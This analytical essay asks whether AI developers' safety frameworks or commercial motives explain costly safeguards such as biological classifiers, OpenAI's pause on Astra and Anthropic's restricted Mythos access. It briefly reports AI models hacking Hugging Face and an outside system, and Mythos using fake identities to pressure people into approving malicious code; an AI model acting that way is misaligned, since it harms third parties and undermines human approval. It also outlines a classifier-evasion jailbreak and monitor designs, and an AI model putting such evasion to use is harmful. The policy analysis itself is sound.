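Distillation lets a competitor copy some of a model's abilities from its answers, without stealing its weights. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* compares the reported cost of developing OpenAI's GPT-5, more than $2 billion, with about $6 million for DeepSeek's R1. The comparison exaggerates the saving, because the $6 million covers only the additional computing for training. Even so, a developer could lose a lot of revenue to a cheaper imitation.

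It is uncertain whether trade-secret law can prevent distillation, since developers sell their models' answers to anyone who pays. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secret lawyer, told The New York Times in June 2026 that it was not clear whether distillation was illegal, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler’s Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*. Developers therefore have reason to use technical defences as well, such as limiting how many questions one account can ask.

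Defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, can also reduce misuse. The new model may gain dangerous knowledge without the original's misuse filters, and its developer may then publish the weights. But the history of Anthropic's framework suggests that money is the more constant motive. The first version required protection against distillation even for ASL-2 models. Anthropic dropped this requirement in October 2024 because those models were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Yet by 2026 Anthropic was among the American companies publicly accusing Chinese competitors of distilling their models.

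Outsiders could separate the motives by seeing which answers a developer protects most, but developers publish too little about these defences to allow this. A developer worried mainly about weapons would concentrate on biology and chemistry, while one that wanted to protect revenue would also guard its models' programming skill, which many customers pay for.

OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for a related decision. When it released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's raw reasoning, the text o1 writes while working out an answer, and showed users a summary instead. OpenAI said it had considered user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of bad behaviour, such as manipulation of users. It wanted to leave the reasoning unaltered so that it would remain useful for monitoring, but did not want to show users text it had not trained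 to follow its rules. A competitor could also learn a lot from the raw reasoning, because it contains the steps as well as the answer.

OpenAI could have monitored the reasoning while showing it to users, so monitoring alone does not explain why the company hid it. The worry about unfiltered text is a better safety reason, but competitive advantage would probably have been reason enough on its own. OpenAI did not cite its framework as a reason. Four months later, DeepSeek showed R1's reasoning in full and allowed others to use the model's outputs for distillation.

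## Safeguards that cost the developer sales or time

OpenAI probably lost few customers by hiding o1's reasoning, and doing so made the model harder to copy. By the cost test, a safeguard that loses the developer money is more likely to result from its safety framework.

### The falling price of a biological classifier

Anthropic's first classifiers for blocking weapons requests were far too strict to use in a product. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Anthropic then built a second version from smaller models, with a longer list of harmless topics. This version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. In automated tests, it cut the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to less than 5%.

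Both figures are for a classifier that covered only chemical weapons. The refusal figure comes from 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same methods to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, the classifiers wrongly blocked about 1.74% of traffic. The filter blocked people who asked about chemistry more often than other users.

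In a footnote, Sharma and colleagues describe the work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its safety policy, which matches Karnofsky's account of how the classifiers came about. They considered the drawbacks small enough for practical use. A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same drawbacks had made the system less practical to deploy.

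Cunningham and colleagues, who also work at Anthropic, made the classifiers cheaper to run and harder to fool. The older design checked prompts and answers separately, so an attacker could get the model to use a code, such as calling dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A classifier that checks the prompt and answer together can detect the code, but it costs more to run. The researchers then saved money by screening every exchange with a cheap detector and sending only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. In the final version, the cheap detector is a probe, which costs almost nothing to run because it uses numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer.

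| System | Computing cost (older design = 100) | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, with separate checks on prompts and answers | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, then a stronger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, then a stronger classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

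Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, but this compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from the first paper, which used a different test. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the older design in the table.

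The lower cost makes it harder to tell why Anthropic runs the classifiers. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion a year running its models and would lose $50 billion if someone used one of them in a biological attack. Classifiers that add 23.7% to its computing bill cost $237 million a year, so they pay for themselves only if they prevent at least one such attack every 211 years on average. Classifiers that add 1% cost $10 million a year and need to prevent only one every 5,000 years. A company that cared only about profit might run the 1% classifiers even if it would reject the more expensive ones.

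By the cost test, the framework therefore deserves the most credit for the early period, when Anthropic was developing the classifiers and first putting them into its products. By 2026, ordinary caution about lawsuits could have been enough reason to keep them running. But Anthropic got to a system that was cheap to run by first building an expensive one, and its policy may deserve credit for that. A cheap method is also easier for competitors to adopt without a framework. OpenAI already used a similar system, in which a fast filter checks whether a conversation is about biology before a more expensive classifier examines it.

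The inconvenience to customers increased again when Anthropic's models became more capable. Some requests to Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, are redirected to a weaker model. According to WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Fable 5 as a Mythos Class AI Model* (2026), this happens in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's safeguards cover hacking as well as biology. Still, a programmer is much more likely to notice Fable's safeguards than the earlier ones.

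Anthropic also decided to keep records of Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, even for customers who previously had zero-retention agreements. According to VKTR, the records help Anthropic detect jailbreaks spread over several requests and reduce mistaken blocks, and Anthropic promised not to train its models on them. Companies in regulated industries may have to ask their lawyers before accepting this rule, and some may choose another supplier.

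Anthropic could still have commercial reasons to accept these drawbacks, such as avoiding an attack traced to Claude and selling Fable 5 without a long delay. Buyers may also see safeguards as part of a better product. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggested that the launch of Fable 5.1 could be a pattern for the industry, with developers offering tools that address customers' worries alongside a more intelligent model. Anthropic could have all of these reasons without a safety framework, but they depend on large and uncertain future benefits, while it has to pay for the extra computing and deal with annoyed customers immediately.

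### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

Stopping work on a new model can cost a developer much more than running a classifier. By July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking skills had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI found that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the break-in, might be even better at hacking.

Most of what OpenAI stopped was reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the first restrictions on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the rest of the timeline.

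| When | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| Immediately after the break-in | It stopped running its frontier models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restored a limited version fairly quickly |
| In the weeks after the break-in | It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training |
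| 7 August | It stopped any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was much of the work with Astra |
| 28 August | It restarted the large run |
| 1 September | It was still holding back some smaller experiments, but planned to release Astra soon |

OpenAI did not say exactly when the two weeks began. It reported "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no total. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it watches. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the computing OpenAI used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million. Work on customer products continued throughout, so OpenAI lost research time and delayed a future product but did not have to give up existing sales.

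### Whether the framework required the halt

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a "Critical" level for the most dangerous models. When a model reaches it, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

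Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. Read literally, the framework calls for a halt to development, but OpenAI allowed some training and testing of Astra to continue if it met the new security requirements.

OpenAI has a reasonable defence. On 7 August it concluded only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and it did not confirm until 1 September that Astra had reached that level. The rule also lets development resume once OpenAI has specified its standards, which takes much less time than building everything they require. A separate part of the framework requires adequate safeguards during development, but it lets OpenAI's leaders decide what is adequate after hearing from an internal advisory group.

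OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August it still described the update as future work. Two weeks later it announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release, but it did not announce a new framework. The rules for Critical models were therefore unfinished at the time of the announcement.

The framework had less to do with the two-week pause than with the other restrictions. OpenAI linked the pause, which covered several models, to the Hugging Face break-in. The finding about Astra had narrower effects that are easier to trace. Until then, OpenAI had required its new monitoring when its most capable models used tools in training and tests. On 7 August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. It also applied its strictest security rules to work with Astra and stopped any that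 did not comply. A company without a framework might also have tightened its security, but it would not have had a written definition of "Critical" to help it decide when to do so.

### Other reasons to stop

OpenAI would have had good reasons to act even without its framework. Its models had just attacked another company, which could sue or complain publicly. A model that can escape from a test can also attack the developer's own systems, which hold its weights and research secrets.

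OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its products at the time would have prevented the break-in. It had protected the models it sold better than the ones it was testing internally, which is what we would expect on the market view, since customers see only the models being sold. If OpenAI had applied its product safeguards to the tests, it might not have needed such an expensive pause.

Politicians were paying attention too. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, described incidents at several developers. Meta had disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Anthropic's Mythos created fake online identities to pressure people into approving malicious code. In July, members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers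 to be able to shut down their models. In early August, the European Union gained powers to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers.

This pressure probably made OpenAI more willing to accept delays and to announce them, but it explains the timing less well. OpenAI published its first statement about Astra the day after it concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level, so the test results appear to have determined the timing. In *OpenAI Pauses Astra Model Over Critical Cybersecurity Risk Concerns*, Paganini (2026) called this the first time a developer had publicly slowed work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

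OpenAI's commitment to its framework was in dispute that month. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covered a Financial Times report that in July the company had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said the team remained. Even if the report was right, other staff could have run the tests on Astra, but a framework is easier to ignore when nobody is responsible for applying it.

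Six months earlier, Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier AI company would unilaterally pause or significantly slow development because of such a policy. The August halt doesn't clearly prove him wrong. Two weeks without some kinds of training, while product work continues, is a short delay, and OpenAI restarted its largest run ten days after announcing the hold. The framework was most responsible for the narrowest part of the halt.

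Still, OpenAI slowed down before its competitors had agreed to. In the same month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Karnofsky had thought that a framework could not make a company stop for long. OpenAI's conduct suggests that a framework may help make a company stop briefly, at least just after a frightening accident.

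### Mythos for a few customers, Fable for everyone

A developer can also finish a model and then refuse to sell it to most people. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It published a 244-page description of the model without putting the model on general sale, which it had never done before, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Instead, it formed a consortium, Project Glasswing, whose members could use the model to fix important software before attackers had anything similar.

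WaveSpeed counted about 50 organisations with access to Anthropic's best model and reported that Anthropic had offered them $100 million in credits. The credits cost Anthropic less than that, since it paid only for the computing. It gave up more in potential revenue by not selling the model to everyone.

That sacrifice ended in June, when Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that block help with hacking and sensitive biology. It also gave selected users Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic had gone from considering no existing safeguards sufficient to selling a public version in less than three months. Anthropic kept the same division in later versions, and in December its *Claude Mythos 5.2* was available only to vetted specialists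 in computer security and the life sciences.

Scarce computing power could explain the original restriction. *Too dangerous or just too expensive?* describes how, in the weeks after the announcement, observers began to point to the cost of running Mythos Preview and Anthropic's limited capacity. The model may have been expensive to run, since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 sell for less than half its price, according to VKTR. However, a company short of computing power can usually raise its price until demand falls, without vetting its customers.

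Anthropic has kept Mythos and Fable separate since June, and cost cannot explain why. They run on the same model and launched at the same price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text), so serving a Mythos customer should cost about as much as serving a Fable customer. The equal prices are also evidence against Mythos being simply a luxury version, since companies normally charge more for those.

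Anthropic may have benefited in other ways. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell attracts attention, which is useful to a company preparing to sell shares. Project Glasswing also brought Anthropic closer to government officials and to large technology companies such as Amazon. But publicity explains the dramatic announcement better than it explains the continued vetting. By December the public had been able to use a version of the model for six months, and the restriction was no longer news.

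The US government also had some influence over who could use Mythos 5. After the model's release, US export controls made it unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored access for a group of US organisations only after the government had approved.

Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview is hard to credit to its safety framework. Two months earlier, the company had replaced some of its firm commitments with public goals, which gave its leaders more freedom to release a dangerous model. Their own judgement about the danger and their fear of being blamed for a wave of cyberattacks may have been enough to make them withhold it.

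OpenAI's similar decision about Astra is more clearly connected to a framework. It planned to sell the model generally but limit its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first, and then to more people who defend computer systems. Fortune (2026) noted that Astra was the first model OpenAI planned to release that met its Critical threshold. The framework allowed the release only if safeguards made the risk of severe harm sufficiently small. OpenAI warned that these safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including tasks that did not seem related to security, and would cause more trouble at launch than it wanted in the long run. A company that accepts complaints from paying customers to satisfy a written standard passes the cost test better than one that restricts a model it may not have been able to serve widely.

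### The refusal to lift limits for the Pentagon

Anthropic also gave up business when it refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. No safety framework required these limits. Anthropic's framework covers dangers such as biological attacks and models that escape human control, and a model can be useful for spying on citizens without crossing any of the framework's thresholds.

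Anthropic's military contract was worth up to $200 million. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was earning almost that much every day, though it was smaller when the dispute began. The government's response threatened a much larger loss, because designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk could deter other customers. In October the company was still waiting for the courts to rule.

The refusal makes it harder to credit frameworks for expensive safeguards. If Anthropic's leaders will risk a dispute with the government over limits that are not in their framework, they might also have paid for biological classifiers without a framework. Their convictions could explain both the framework and the expensive safeguards.

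A defender of the market view could reply that Anthropic was protecting its reputation, since giving in might have driven away employees and customers who had chosen the company for its principles. This is possible, but refusing for that reason would have been risky, because the company lost government business immediately and nobody could be sure how many people would reward the refusal.

The case is harder to reconcile with the market view in another respect, because a very large customer wanted fewer safeguards and used its power to punish the supplier that kept them. An army that wants to use a model for surveillance, like a customer who buys one to write spam, gains from the use that the safeguard prevents.

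### Promises that gave way

Anthropic's commitment to pause training if it could not protect a dangerous model's weights was potentially one of the most expensive promises in any framework. The company dropped it in February 2026, when, according to Karnofsky, its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the next thresholds within two years. He thought meeting the old requirements by then would have meant pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar.

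Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Instead, it moved its most ambitious measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow if other developers do not.

Karnofsky denied that this was a broken promise. He wrote that a voluntary pause had never been a central aim of such policies, and that Anthropic's had always let the company revise its commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He argued that a careful developer that stopped alone would mostly help less careful ones overtake it. But he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

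His account suggests that a framework is somewhat hard to change. He began pushing for the new version in February 2025, and it took a year of difficult work. If Anthropic now goes ahead with a model it considers highly dangerous, it must explain in a risk report how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to warn the public and governments. That could be embarrassing, but it would hurt the company far less than a pause would.

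Anthropic kept the classifiers, whose computing overhead had fallen to about 1%, and gave up a commitment that could have stopped much of its work for years. One would expect this if frameworks can make a developer accept moderate sacrifices but not very large ones. Giving up the commitment may also have been the right decision for safety, if Karnofsky is right about the competitors. The cost test can show that a promise was too weak to survive, but not whether keeping it would have made the world safer.

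Other developers have retreated too. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (July 2026) reported an outside review's finding that the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. Zhu similarly found that three quarters of the important changes to frameworks weakened or removed a commitment. Even if the safeguards stay in place at first, staff who want to keep an expensive one have less to point to in a weaker framework when someone proposes removing it.

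Some frameworks leave room for developers to weaken their safeguards later. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's 2025 policies let them take competitors' weaker safeguards into account, and OpenAI's framework has a similar clause with more conditions. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

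The argument for these clauses is that a terrorist needs only one poorly protected model. If one is already available, a second may add little danger, while strict filters on it would still drive away customers. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, points out that this does not hold for every kind of harm. Bad health advice, for example, does more damage as more people receive it. If weak safeguards cause one serious accident per million users, a careless developer with 10 million users causes ten accidents, and a second of the same size causes ten more.

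Developers can also misjudge one another. From the outside, it is hard to measure what a competitor's model can do, and harder to be sure that its safeguards are weaker. A company losing customers to that competitor has a motive to believe they are weaker.

GovAI's analysis warns that standards could fall suddenly, if one careless release leads several developers to lower their safeguards at once, or too gradually for anyone to notice. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards above the competitor's slows such a decline but does not prevent it. Imagine five developers whose safeguards rate 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50 out of 100. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first four could drop to 51, and if the last one then dropped to 40, they could drop to 41. Outsiders would at least see the decline, because each developer would have to announce the change.
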